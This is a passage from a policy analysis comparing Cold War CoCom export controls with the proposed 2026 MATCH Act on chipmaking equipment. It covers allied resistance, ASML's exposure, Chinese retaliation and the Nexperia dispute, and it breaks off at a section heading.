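During the Korean War, CoCom members restricted trade with China and North Korea more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union, a gap officials called the China differential. The 1954 compromise widened it, because members shortened the Soviet list and left the China list unchanged. The Joint Operating Committee's *Consolidation of International China Embargo List (ICEL)* (1954) shows that the China list was still based on the international list from before the August cuts. A British firm could now sell goods to the Soviet Union that it could not sell to China, and nothing stopped the Soviet Union from passing them on. The intelligence estimate had warned of this, and of resentment among countries that wanted to trade with China, especially Japan.

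The United States wanted to keep the differential. In December 1955, when Britain proposed to remove items on its own, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned the foreign secretary, Harold Macmillan, that this would cause "a collapse of the entire cooperative structure". The Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* reproduces the message. Dulles offered to negotiate, and Britain held off, but in January 1956 it told Washington that it wanted the whole differential gone within a year, according to an American paper, *Summary Report and Recommendations*.

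Washington blocked every attempt to revise the embargo list, so the list stayed as strict as ever on paper and allies used exceptions instead. Kalijarvi's State Department memorandum, *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs*, puts the value of exceptions requested for embargoed goods at $3 million in 1954, $10 million in 1955 and more than $79 million in 1956.

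In April 1957 the United States offered to ease some of the controls if members tightened the exceptions procedure, according to the New Zealand newspaper The Press (1957). The British government replied that it was "farcical" to let goods go to Russia but not to China, according to the same paper's *Trade with China* (1957). On 30 May, after three weeks of talks, the foreign secretary told Parliament that Britain would use the same lists for China and the Soviet bloc. Lloyd (1957) presented the change as consistent with allied cooperation, because goods under embargo for the Soviet bloc would stay under embargo for China.

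The committee that ran the China controls stopped operating separately that year. The United States kept its own total embargo on China, though within a week Eisenhower admitted that he saw little advantage in the differential. Contrary to Dulles's warning, CoCom lasted another 37 years. China offered Britain only a small market, because it could not increase its exports much and so had little money for imports. Britain broke ranks because its ministers objected to a rule that inconvenienced exporters and that they could not defend as a security measure while China could get the goods through the Soviet Union.

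### The Siberian pipeline

In the early 1980s West European governments were working with the Soviet Union on a pipeline that would bring them Siberian gas. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan barred American firms from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to American firms' foreign subsidiaries and to European firms that made such equipment under American licences. The other CoCom members had never agreed to restrict this equipment.

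European governments told their firms to ignore the order and fulfil their contracts. Britain was losing jobs over the ban, and its prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, said "We have been deeply wounded by a friend". The British also resented that American farmers could still sell wheat to the Soviet Union, since Reagan had ended the grain embargo the year before. He lifted the pipeline sanctions in November 1982, about five months after extending them. Lind and Mastanduno cite a judgement that the Soviet Union was "virtually unaffected".

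The pipeline dispute was an unusually bad case for coercing allies. The Europeans wanted the gas, had signed the contracts, and did not accept that selling pipes and turbines endangered them. Reagan was using trade to punish the Soviet Union over Poland, while the allies had joined CoCom to keep military technology out of Soviet hands. The dispute is therefore a poor guide to how allies would react if Washington used U.S. law to enforce controls whose purpose they shared.

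### Toshiba and Kongsberg

American pressure worked much better in 1987. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, had sold Soviet buyers computer-controlled milling machines in breach of CoCom rules. American investigators concluded that a Leningrad shipyard had used them to make quieter propellers, which made Soviet submarines harder for NATO to track. Congress later barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company from the American market for three years, and Japan raised its penalties for illegal exports.

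The machines were on a list that Japan and Norway had accepted, and selling them harmed their own alliance. American politicians were demanding that both governments enforce a promise they had already made, whereas in 1982 Reagan had tried to impose a new one. One breach also led to another, as Toshiba had turned the Soviet buyers down until it learned that French firms were selling them similar equipment. The French government defended those sales, arguing that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom "did not work very well".

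### When allies followed the American lead

Michael Mastanduno wrote *Economic Containment*, the standard history of the committee, and applied its argument to the China controls in the article with Jennifer Lind. In this account, allies cooperated best in the late 1950s and the 1960s, when Washington accepted a narrow list of militarily important goods and put good relations with its allies first. Support weakened in the 1970s, as the United States sought thousands of exceptions for its own firms and other members did the same. It weakened further when American presidents used controls to reward or punish Soviet behaviour.

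Lind and Mastanduno also explain why Washington struggled to keep the list narrow. Many civilian technologies have military uses, every foreign crisis produces calls for new restrictions, and members of Congress gain by accusing officials of weakness. After Soviet troops drove into Afghanistan in trucks from a plant that used Western equipment, American politicians began treating ordinary industrial machinery as strategic.

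The early years fit this account badly, because the embargo list more than tripled between 1949 and 1952 while new members kept joining. The Office of Technology Assessment and Bown both attribute the cooperation of that period to American economic leverage. On that view, the list shrank later because Washington could no longer make allies accept a long one. The two explanations imply much the same for 1954 and 1957, but they differ over the 1970s, when the leverage had gone. European and Japanese officials still told the office's researchers that CoCom was useful, and nobody in the West German government questioned the embargo on military technology, which favours Mastanduno's explanation. Leverage probably explains how Washington got allies to accept a list of 285 items, and agreement about the threat explains why a list half as long lasted for decades.

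*America's Commercial Cold War*, a historical dissertation, also qualifies the account, arguing that presidents wanted flexible control over trade policy but could not have it because power was spread across the American government and the Western alliance. If so, a president could not simply choose to lead with a short list. The Senate's pursuit of the 1954 cuts supports this view, and Mastanduno's description of Congress comes close to it.

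### What carries over to chip equipment

Like the technologies CoCom controlled, chipmaking equipment comes from a few friendly countries, but it has even fewer suppliers. CoCom also had to seek cooperation from neutral Sweden and Switzerland, which made some of the embargoed goods but never joined.

The costs of the Cold War embargo and of today's semiconductor controls are both uneven. In 1954 American analysts expected that shortening the embargo list would bring Western Europe useful sales and the United States almost none, so Washington was asking its allies for a sacrifice it hardly shared. Today Washington can at least point to the sales its own toolmakers have lost in China.

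CoCom members also belonged to military alliances directed against the country they were embargoing. Japan has a territorial dispute with China, but the Netherlands and Germany face no direct Chinese military threat. The Warsaw Pact accounted for at most 10 per cent of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can retaliate by withholding critical minerals. Britain defied Washington in 1957 over a much smaller market, yet the chip coalition has held, and the Dutch and Japanese governments widened their controls in 2025. Trade with the target evidently matters less when allies accept the reason for restricting a particular machine.

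CoCom's members applied its decisions at the same time, which left less room for the kind of stockpiling that followed each American chip rule. Each member could also veto the others' exceptions, whereas the Dutch and Japanese governments issue their licences on their own authority. A quiet rise in these licences, like the rise in exceptions for China in 1956, could therefore make the controls ineffective before any government openly abandoned them.

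Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, and the analyst Emily Weinstein have proposed a successor to CoCom. Lind and Mastanduno advise against it because a formal body would force countries such as South Korea to choose publicly between the United States and China, and some might refuse to join. In 1979, West German officials similarly predicted that a formal CoCom would collapse because France would not acknowledge it in public. The unpublished understanding of January 2023 avoided this problem in the same way CoCom did.

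## Using American law to bind allied suppliers

Each CoCom member enforced the embargo under its own law, and Washington had little leverage over a government that chose not to enforce it. The United States has more leverage over makers of chipmaking equipment, because nearly every advanced machine contains American parts or depends on American technology. American officials can claim jurisdiction over a machine built in the Netherlands or Japan, then drop the claim once that ally adopts the same rule. The MATCH Act would write this exchange into law and set a deadline for allies to adopt the same rules.

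### Claiming jurisdiction and giving it up

In 2019 Washington could not simply forbid ASML to ship an EUV machine to China, because the machine's American content fell below the de minimis threshold. According to the pro-Trump newsletter amuse on X, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte.

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security found a method that did not depend on a product's American content. In May 2020 it extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American equipment. In August it extended the rule to any chip made with American equipment if Huawei was a party to the sale. TSMC, which could not run its factories without American machines, stopped supplying Huawei in September. Taiwan's government did not have to adopt any rule of its own.

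The October 2023 equipment rules let allies avoid an American control by imposing their own. The Bureau cut the de minimis threshold to zero for two ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, when they were going to advanced Chinese fabs. The zero threshold did not apply if the exporting country controlled the machines itself. The Dutch government began controlling them in September 2024 and took over licensing.

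That same week the Bureau used the idea more widely. It began requiring licences to export certain chipmaking machines, quantum computers and gate-all-around technology to any destination, but created an exception that let exporters ship these items to countries with equivalent controls without applying for a licence.

The rule of 2 December 2024 claimed jurisdiction over advanced machines that foreign firms make with American technology and sell to China, even if the machines contain almost no American parts. It exempted shipments from the Netherlands and Japan but gave South Korean firms no exemption.

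The clearest success was the September 2024 transfer, but in exchange Washington gave up its say over individual licences. Chinese imports of the NXT:1980i also seem to have barely fallen the next year.

The December exemption is harder to judge because the Dutch and Japanese governments had probably agreed to their new lists before the Bureau granted it. The only comparison is South Korea, which had not matched the American rules by March 2025 even though Washington had hinted at an exemption. The case of one country that feared Chinese retaliation is weak evidence about whether offering an exemption works.

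The bigger weakness was that the exemption required too little of allies. Dutch and Japanese firms could keep selling from their home countries to the 140 companies Washington had just listed, even if their governments did not restrict those buyers. An ally that was already exempt gained nothing more by restricting named companies or servicing, and neither government did so.

### What the MATCH Act would require

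Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 2 April 2026 with five Republican and five Democratic co-sponsors. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version that month by 36 votes to 8, according to amuse on X. The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as that version is titled, sets out a sequence of duties for the Commerce and State departments, working with Defense and Energy.

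Officials would have 90 days to list "key chokepoint" equipment and key factories, and would repeat the review every year for five years. A machine or component would belong on the list if no country of concern, chiefly China, makes a comparable one in high volume, so the discretionary part of the list would shrink as Chinese toolmakers improve. The text also sets a minimum list by citing existing control-list entries. For one of these entries, it sets aside the overlay limit, so the control would cover every immersion machine and ASML could not avoid it by selling a slightly less accurate model.

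Three kinds of factory count as key:

- plants in a country of concern that make advanced chips;
- any plant of SMIC, CXMT or YMTC that American rules already restricted at the start of 2026;
- any plant of a Chinese toolmaker.

The last category would cut off finished foreign machines and parts for Chinese ones. Existing plants in China owned by foreign companies such as Samsung and SK Hynix are exempt as long as they stay foreign-owned, but new foreign-owned plants that make advanced chips are not.

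From the day of enactment, officials would have to press allied supplier countries to adopt countrywide controls on the listed equipment, a presumption of denial for sales to the listed factories, and a licence requirement for servicing there. After 120 days they would report to Congress on progress and on any further incentives that allies might need. An "allied supplier country" is any country outside the countries of concern that makes the listed equipment. Because making components counts, Germany would probably qualify as well as the Netherlands and Japan.

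By day 240 officials would have to certify that all these countries had put the controls into force, or name those that had not. Allied rules may differ in form as long as they have the "same practical effect" as the American ones. A government that cannot restrict a company by name could therefore list a machine and refuse every licence for it. The present Dutch practice of approving some applications case by case would not meet this test, because the American standard is a presumption of denial. The American controls would apply only to exports from the countries named, so a reluctant government could not hold up relief for the others, as it could have done in CoCom.

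If certification fails, the Commerce Department must extend American controls to the laggards' exports. It could do this directly, by repealing existing exemptions, or by restricting what foreign toolmakers may do with essential American components. The de minimis threshold would be zero, so a single controlled American part would bring a European machine under American rules. The text also covers any machine containing a chip presumably designed or made with American technology, which includes almost every modern machine. The Bureau would write to the heads of the affected companies, setting out their obligations and the penalties.

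Servicing machines at listed factories would need a licence. The definition of servicing covers remote help, software updates, training and the "transfer of industry best practices for maintenance". The committee text is unclear about how officials should treat applications. The servicing clause requires only a licence, but a later clause requires officials to certify each year that they review servicing applications under the same presumption of denial as sales. The first certification is due at day 180, two months before the deadline for allies, so officials could hardly make it truthfully. The date is probably left over from the original bill, which gave allies 150 days.

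The Secretary of Commerce could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if the State, Defense and Energy secretaries agreed. They would have to certify that the extension served national security "despite the risk that countries of concern may take advantage of the delay", and that an ally was taking concrete, verifiable steps. They would also have to describe what they had done to prevent stockpiling in the meantime. The text does not require measures against stockpiling during the first 240 days, when buyers would already know the date after which they might lose access to the machines. If Chinese fabs kept importing NXT:1980i machines at the 2025 rate of about 89 a year, 59 would arrive in 240 days and 73 in 300, adding roughly a fifth to a quarter to the 270 they already have.

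Once an ally has matched every control, officials "may" lift the American controls on its exports. They do not have to, so an ally that complies late has no guarantee of relief. If the ally later weakens its controls, officials must reimpose the American ones within 60 days. The committee added that an ally can weaken its controls through its licensing practices. That would cover quiet exceptions like those that undermined the China list in 1956, but only if officials noticed them and were willing to say so.

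The Act would expire five years after enactment. The Commerce Department could then keep the rules under its general powers, but a president could also drop them.

A separate clause provides that the Act does not require restrictions on American firms where allied controls fall short. This shows that the bill is about competition between toolmakers as well as China.

### House and Senate versions

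Senators Pete Ricketts, Andy Kim, Jim Risch and Chuck Schumer introduced the Senate bill in April. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*, describes a 150-day deadline with one conditional extension of up to 90 days. The longest possible wait under the Senate bill is therefore 240 days, the same as the ordinary wait under the House committee's bill.

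Under the House committee's text, American controls follow automatically unless officials certify that every ally has adopted matching controls. In the Senate's version, as Zhang describes it, the Commerce Department must act if diplomatic options are exhausted and further delay would materially undermine national security. An administration that disliked the law could decline to find that these conditions were met. The House text gives allies more time but the American government less discretion. That is a larger difference than the difference in tone that ChinaTalk finds between the two chambers' bills.

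In June, Baumgartner offered another version as an amendment to the House defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). It kept the 240-day and 60-day periods but had officials consult allies during the review, and it let officials send certifications and several reports to Congress confidentially. An ally could then match the American rules without Beijing learning of it from a published American document, much as the unpublished understanding of January 2023 allowed.

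| Provision | House bill, 2 April | House committee text | Senate version | Defence bill, as reported in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days | Reports differ: 150 days or eight months |
| Single extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days | Up to 90 days | – |
| What triggers American controls | No certification that all allies match | No certification that all allies match | Diplomacy exhausted and delay harmful | – |
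| Servicing at listed factories | Licence, always refused | Licence, treatment unclear | Licence, always refused | Licence, no outright ban |

The length of the deadline matters because allied governments have been slow. Japan's first rule, which took 289 days, and the first two Dutch rules would all have missed a 240-day deadline. Of the three, only Japan's would have met the House committee's extended deadline. The Dutch order of April 2025 took 120 days and would have met either deadline. But the MATCH Act requires more than any of those rounds did.

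### Into the defence bill

Lawmakers have tried to pass the MATCH Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, a defence bill that has passed every year for half a century. The attempt was under way by July, when lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures to the bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed its own version of the bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). On 12 November, three House committee chairmen called for the final bill to include the MATCH Act.

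A similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, failed at this stage last year after Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied to have it removed. It would have given American customers first call on AI chips. This time the bill got through. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on Thursday 3 December, after House and Senate leaders had agreed. The negotiators made few changes, but they softened the servicing provision, so that firms such as ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines instead of being banned from doing so.

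On 4 December the negotiators had not yet released the text, though people familiar with the talks expected it within days. Press accounts of the allies' deadline differ. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* puts it at eight months, which fits the House committee's 240 days, while Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, puts it at 150 days.

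Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, and the president had to sign it. Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* describes continuing disputes on 5 December over other parts of the bill, including military cooperation with Israel. If the president signed it on 20 December, a 150-day deadline would fall on 19 May 2027 and a 240-day deadline on 17 August. With the House committee's extension, allies would have until 16 October.

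### Closing gaps and binding presidents

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* (2026) makes the main case for the bill. It argues that a countrywide ban would defeat front companies, and that matching allied rules would stop the backfilling and stockpiling that follow each round of American controls. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that the five largest toolmakers' sales to Chinese state-owned enterprises rose from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024. Even amuse on X, which opposes the bill, accepts that these figures justify tougher action.

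The bill would also end a long pause in rule updates. The Bureau updated its rules every year from 2022 to 2024, but according to ChinaTalk it has made no substantive update since December 2024, and the Trump administration has considered loosening the rules. Opponents of a mandate have to explain why the administration has not used its existing power to withdraw the Dutch and Japanese exemptions.

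The Act's sunset clause weakens ChinaTalk's prediction that the Act will make the controls nearly permanent because no president could reverse them alone. A law signed this month would bind President Trump and, for nearly three years, the president who takes office in January 2029. It would lapse in December 2031, before the AI Futures Project expects China to have commercial immersion machines for 7 nm chips. If that forecast is right, the controls would lose their legal backing while they were still effective.

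A law could also help presidents in talks with Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told members of Congress, about a different bill, that it was useful to be able to say "I'm happy to refer things to the Hill." ChinaTalk compares this with the Jackson-Vanik amendment of 1974, which denied the Soviet Union normal trade terms, and argues that there was little backlash because the measure came from Congress. The example is a poor one, because Moscow renounced its 1972 trade agreement with Washington in January 1975. ChinaTalk also acknowledges that Beijing might retaliate regardless of where the measure came from.

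### Deadlines and bargaining room

Existing law directs the president to seek allied controls "to the extent possible". According to amuse on X, the MATCH Act would replace that latitude with an equivalence test, and American negotiators would lose offers that are better overall but fail the test. In the newsletter's hypothetical example, the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, meets President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Jetten offers to stop servicing the best scanners at several advanced Chinese plants at once and to share intelligence about their users. In return, he wants case-by-case licensing to continue for some older factories. Under the Act, Trump could not accept that deal as a permanent settlement.

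Trump could still accept most of it as an interim step. The House committee text does not stop an ally from ending servicing early, and doing so would help justify the waiver. But the president could not promise that the concession would be enough.

The newsletter's best example of room to bargain is the trade truce of 2025. Washington suspended its rule on listed companies' affiliates for one year, and in return Beijing suspended new controls on rare earths and restored shipments from the Chinese plants of Nexperia, a Dutch maker of basic chips for cars. Supporters of the MATCH Act would probably cite the same deal as a reason to pass it, because a president gave up part of the chip controls to get minerals. The two sides disagree over whether restrictions on chipmaking equipment should be negotiable at all.

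Supporters reply that a fixed deadline makes the threat believable. The Foundation for American Innovation calls it a "credible commitment", since allies have less reason to wait if they know Washington must act. How strong that effect is depends on what the ally would lose either way. If it matches, its firms lose their Chinese sales, S, and the country may suffer Chinese retaliation, R. If it refuses, Washington imposes the controls with probability p. Its firms then lose the same sales and also bear the cost, C, of American licensing and penalties. Matching is the cheaper course when

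S + R < p(S + C), which means p > (S + R) ÷ (S + C)

With the invented values S = 100, R = 10 and C = 20, the ally should match only if it thinks enforcement is more than 92 per cent likely. If retaliation would cost more than American licensing, it should not match even when enforcement is certain. Instead, it can let Washington impose the rule and tell Beijing that it had no choice. A reward worth 30 for matching would lower the threshold from 92 to 67 per cent, which is a reason to take seriously the "positive incentives" that ChinaTalk finds in the Senate's bill.

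The inequality leaves out an ally's own worries about Chinese weapons and its wish to stay on good terms with Washington, both of which would make the ally more willing to match. But 92 per cent is a high bar for this administration. White House officials told the Europeans that the bill was Congress's idea and that they had not wanted it, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch government rejects the bill's reach over ASML. The government has said it would ask Washington not to enforce the law. ChinaTalk expects the administration to do the bare minimum.

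The heaviest penalties would also hurt the United States. American officials could in theory cut ASML off from American technology, but Intel and Micron depend on ASML's machines. Allied suppliers may obey anyway, as ASML did in 2023. The Act could therefore reduce sales without any allied government agreeing to it, though it would then depend on American enforcement alone.

### Rules that go out of date

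Three industry groups, including SEMI, urged Senate leaders on 16 October to reconsider the export-control amendments, warning that technical definitions written into law become outdated. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026), by a former congressman, describes a precedent. The 1998 defence bill, which he voted for, placed commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of the American rules. Congress did not let the president move satellites back to the ordinary export rules until the defence bill signed in January 2013.

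The comparison with the satellite rules holds better for rigidity than for designing out American parts. Those rules left European satellite makers free to sell to China, whereas the MATCH Act is meant to bind European toolmakers too. A toolmaker would also struggle to escape the Act by changing suppliers, because the chips in its machines would still come from factories that use American equipment. The Act's annual reviews and sunset clause partly address the objection that its definitions will become outdated. However, its minimum list refers to control entries as they stood on 1 January 2026, and officials could not remove a machine from the list even if China had begun to make an equivalent.

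### Memory supply

Benson and Linafelter's main commercial objection, in their CSIS analysis, is that memory chips are already in short supply. Prices rose by about 90 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, and data centres were on course to take 70 per cent of the year's supply. Large cloud companies have secured memory through long-term contracts, so a further shortage would fall hardest on other buyers, such as makers of phones and computers. CXMT and YMTC rely heavily on ASML's machines, and Benson and Linafelter warn that cutting off sales or servicing would reduce the two companies' output. The Hindustan Times raises the same concern about older processors, because China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips and could not expand that production without new DUV machines.

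Losing servicing would threaten output from existing factories, while losing new machines would affect only expansion. CXMT and YMTC may already hold enough lithography machines for about three years of expansion. The reported change from a servicing ban to a licence requirement therefore removes much of the near-term risk, provided officials grant the licences. The Act can raise memory prices only by holding back CXMT and YMTC, which is one of its aims, so a critic cannot consistently argue both that it will do nothing to Chinese chipmaking and that it will cause a memory shortage.

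Consumers outside China would still pay much of the cost, while Micron would gain from higher prices. According to amuse on X, the White House asked congressional staff to limit the bill to equipment for advanced chips. Under that limit, officials would again rely on what a Chinese fab said it was making.

### The staff to run it

The Act would give the Commerce Department a lot of work in a short time. Under the House committee text, its officials would have to help review the equipment, negotiate with every allied supplier country and report to Congress twice before the deadline. They would then have to judge whether foreign licensing practice has the same effect as their own. The text provides no money for this work. Benson and Linafelter point out that the Bureau has lost many staff, including experts who negotiated earlier agreements, and has cut back contact with foreign governments.

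The automatic trigger is a partial answer, since Washington could impose the controls even if the talks went badly. But that outcome would need the most staff, because American officials would be licensing sales and repairs by companies in several countries. Under the softened servicing clause, every repair by ASML's or Tokyo Electron's engineers at a restricted fab could need American permission. An understaffed Bureau might let applications pile up, which would amount to the ban the negotiators removed, or approve them in bulk and leave the servicing gap open.

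## Allied governments' willingness to go further in 2025 and 2026

The Bureau could run the MATCH Act with far fewer people if the Dutch and Japanese governments adopted matching controls and did the licensing themselves. Both last widened their equipment controls in the spring of 2025. Neither seems to have added another chipmaking machine to its national list by early October 2026, judging by *What Is the MATCH Act?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for exporters. In those eighteen months, Beijing punished Dutch and Japanese companies, Washington approved sales of advanced chips to China, and members of Congress asked the allies to do more. Any of these could have made allied ministers less willing to go further.

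### What the toolmakers would lose

Chipmaking equipment is the Netherlands' largest export to China, Japan's second largest and the United States' third largest. According to Hamamoto, Representative Baumgartner uses this ranking to promote the MATCH Act. The ranking may also explain why it is harder to win support for a full ban in the Dutch government than in the American one.

ASML's sales to China are falling as a share of its total sales but hardly at all in money. China provided 29.1 per cent of its net sales in 2025, Zhang reports, or about €9.5 billion. ASML expects about 20 per cent in 2026, but The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China* gives a forecast of €44–45 billion for total sales, so sales to China would still be about €9 billion. Sales to China more than doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, raising China's share of ASML's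 system sales from 14 to 23 per cent.

Estimates of what the MATCH Act would cost ASML vary widely. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that $1 billion to $1.5 billion of service revenue and up to $9 billion of Chinese sales are at risk. JPMorgan analysts expect revenue to be 10 per cent lower than projected and earnings per share about 12 per cent lower, according to *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%* (Pascoe, 2026). In their worst case, ASML would lose up to half of what it earns from servicing immersion machines. The highest estimate of the effect on revenue comes from ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen. IO+ reported in November that Dassen had warned that a full ban on servicing alone would cut revenue by 14–15 per cent and operating income by 16–17 per cent.

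| What ASML would lose | Share of its revenue |
|---|---|
| Service revenue at risk in China (IO+) | about 2–3% (calculated from the 2026 forecast) |
| Effect of the bill (JPMorgan) | 10% |
| Effect of a full servicing ban (Dassen) | 14–15% |
| All sales to China | about 20% |

Dassen's figure is about five times ASML's service revenue at risk in China, so it must cover more than servicing. It makes sense if Chinese fabs would also stop buying machines that nobody is allowed to repair, in which case ASML would lose around 70 per cent of its Chinese business. The negotiators' change from a ban to a licence requirement therefore matters for ASML's machine sales too. Dassen has an interest in a high number, and ASML could recover some of the loss elsewhere, since customers are already asking about orders for 2029 and 2030.

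Japanese toolmakers' sales to China are falling without any new Japanese rule. Global Times' *Japanese chip equipment sales to China fall 10%, as curbs ‘backfire’* relays figures from Japan's Nikkei Asia. The five largest Japanese firms sold about $9.2 billion of equipment in China in the financial year to March 2026, roughly a tenth less than the year before and their first decline. China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales fell from 50 per cent in April–June 2024 to 27 per cent in January–March 2026. Nikkei Asia attributes the decline to Beijing's support for its own toolmakers, although the end of stockpiling probably also contributed.

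Lost sales cannot fully explain Dutch resistance. The government widened its controls when China's share of ASML's sales was near its peak, and it opposes wider ones now that the share has fallen. The size of the request may matter more, since the 2024 rule let ASML keep selling the models it covered and the MATCH Act would not.

### Retaliation from Beijing

The Dutch government has had one severe experience of Chinese retaliation, and it began with an American rule. Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes simple, cheap chips for such things as car airbags and lights. A Chinese technology group, Wingtech, owns it, and more than 70 per cent of its chips pass through China for assembly, testing or packaging. Tan (2026), in *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination*, gives the order of events:

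1. In December 2024 Washington put Wingtech on the Entity List, citing evidence that it had helped the Chinese government acquire sensitive American chip technology. The listing did not cover Nexperia.
2. In September 2025 the Bureau's affiliates rule, which covers companies at least half owned by listed ones, brought in Nexperia.
3. By the end of that month the Dutch government had used emergency powers from the Cold War to take control of Nexperia's Dutch operations. In early October Zhang Xuezheng, the chief executive, was out, and an independent Dutch administrator held Wingtech's voting rights.
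4. China then blocked Nexperia and its subcontractors from exporting components, and told Nexperia's Chinese staff to ignore orders from the Dutch headquarters. By late October Volvo and Volkswagen were warning of factory closures.
5. On 30 October Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a one-year truce that suspended the affiliates rule. On 1 November Beijing announced that it would ease the export ban.
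6. By late January 2026 the Dutch government had given up control of the company as a gesture of goodwill. European carmakers had only just found a way around the shortage.

The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure, but according to court documents, Dutch officials told Nexperia it might get an exemption from the American restrictions if it removed Zhang. Tan adds that the Dutch knew about the rule in advance, but that American officials presented it more like a "ransom note" than an attempt at coordination.

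The Nexperia dispute is weak evidence that Beijing punishes controls on chipmaking machines. The Dutch government had already restricted ASML three times without provoking a comparable response, and this time it had seized a Chinese-owned company. The dispute did show that China can stop European car factories by withholding very cheap chips. A Dutch minister considering a ban on immersion machines has to allow for that, even if Beijing has never withheld chips in response to machine controls. Relief also came through a deal between Washington and Beijing that the Dutch had no part in negotiating.

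Chinese law adds a risk for ASML, because decrees cited by IO+ penalise companies for complying with foreign sanctions. In April 2026 Beijing also issued regulations on supply chain security, which Benson and Linafelter of CSIS describe as combining its export controls and anti-sanctions rules in one framework. If ASML refused to repair a machine because American law forbade the repair, it could be breaking Chinese law, and it has customers and many engineers in China.

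Japan has faced more Chinese measures than the Netherlands has, mostly over Taiwan. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China attacked the island. China then tightened controls on dual-use exports to Japan. In June 2026 it placed 20 Japanese organisations on its export control list and another 20 on a watchlist (Hsiao, 2026, *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists*). Industry minister Ryosei Akazawa objected that controls aimed only at Japan "run counter to international trade practices" (Jiji Press, *Japan to Assess Impact from China's Antidumping Measures*).

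Associated Press' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* (2026) reports that in September Beijing began requiring importers of Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas that fabs use to deposit thin films, to pay customs a deposit of up to 99.2 per cent of a shipment's value. Beijing calls this a provisional anti-dumping measure. It also raises costs for Chinese fabs, since Japan is the leading producer of the purest grade, so Beijing is either confident in other suppliers or willing to make its own chipmakers pay more.

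These measures are weak evidence of how China would respond to a Japanese ban on chipmaking machines, because Japan's equipment controls of 2023 and 2025 came before them and drew mainly protests. The measures may still affect Japan's decision, because Akazawa's ministry is already asking Beijing to withdraw the dual-use controls, and a new equipment ban would make a withdrawal harder to obtain.

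Meanwhile, in November 2025, China suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers, and it has now extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The ban on sales to American military users remains. Allied governments can see that Washington has enough leverage to negotiate relief from Chinese retaliation and that a smaller country may not.

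Tan proposes that allies promise to retaliate jointly. If Beijing blocked Nexperia's chips again, they would all restrict goods that China cannot easily replace, such as precision machine tools or aircraft components. This would address the fear directly, but Tan concedes that it works only if every member takes part. The Dutch would have to believe that an American president would give up a truce with Beijing to protect a Dutch car-chip company.

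### Rules made in Washington

The Dutch government's main stated objection is that each country should set its own export rules. A foreign ministry spokesperson made this point to Politico in November and called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", Stanciuc reports. Dutch members of parliament wrote to the US House of Representatives that the bill replaces partnership with coercion, according to Digi24, a Romanian news site summarising a longer Politico report. Peter Wennink, ASML's former chief executive, went further and complained that the Netherlands and Europe had made too little use of their strategic position in chips.

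Japanese officials had a related complaint in 2023. One told Reuters that there was "an odd discomfort" with American rules that name China, because a government needs only to control the item. According to Verdict's account of the interview, the official explained that Japan cannot sanction a particular country unless that country is directly involved in a conflict. A law that tells Japan to adopt controls against named countries of concern is therefore awkward even for an official who would gladly refuse the licences.

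The Dutch government's concern for sovereignty probably reflects an interest in deciding export licences case by case. IO+ reports that it wants to keep doing so. When Washington claimed jurisdiction over two ASML models in 2023, the Dutch government protected its authority by adopting the rule as its own, and it regained the power to approve sales case by case. The sponsors of the MATCH Act are counting on the same reaction, but under the Act the Dutch would take on the paperwork without that discretion.

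EU member states control their own exports, but the European Commission has been trying to bring their controls closer together. Benson and Linafelter argue that an American measure aimed at the Netherlands would undercut that effort and leave the Dutch to face Chinese retaliation alone.

### American chip sales during the truce

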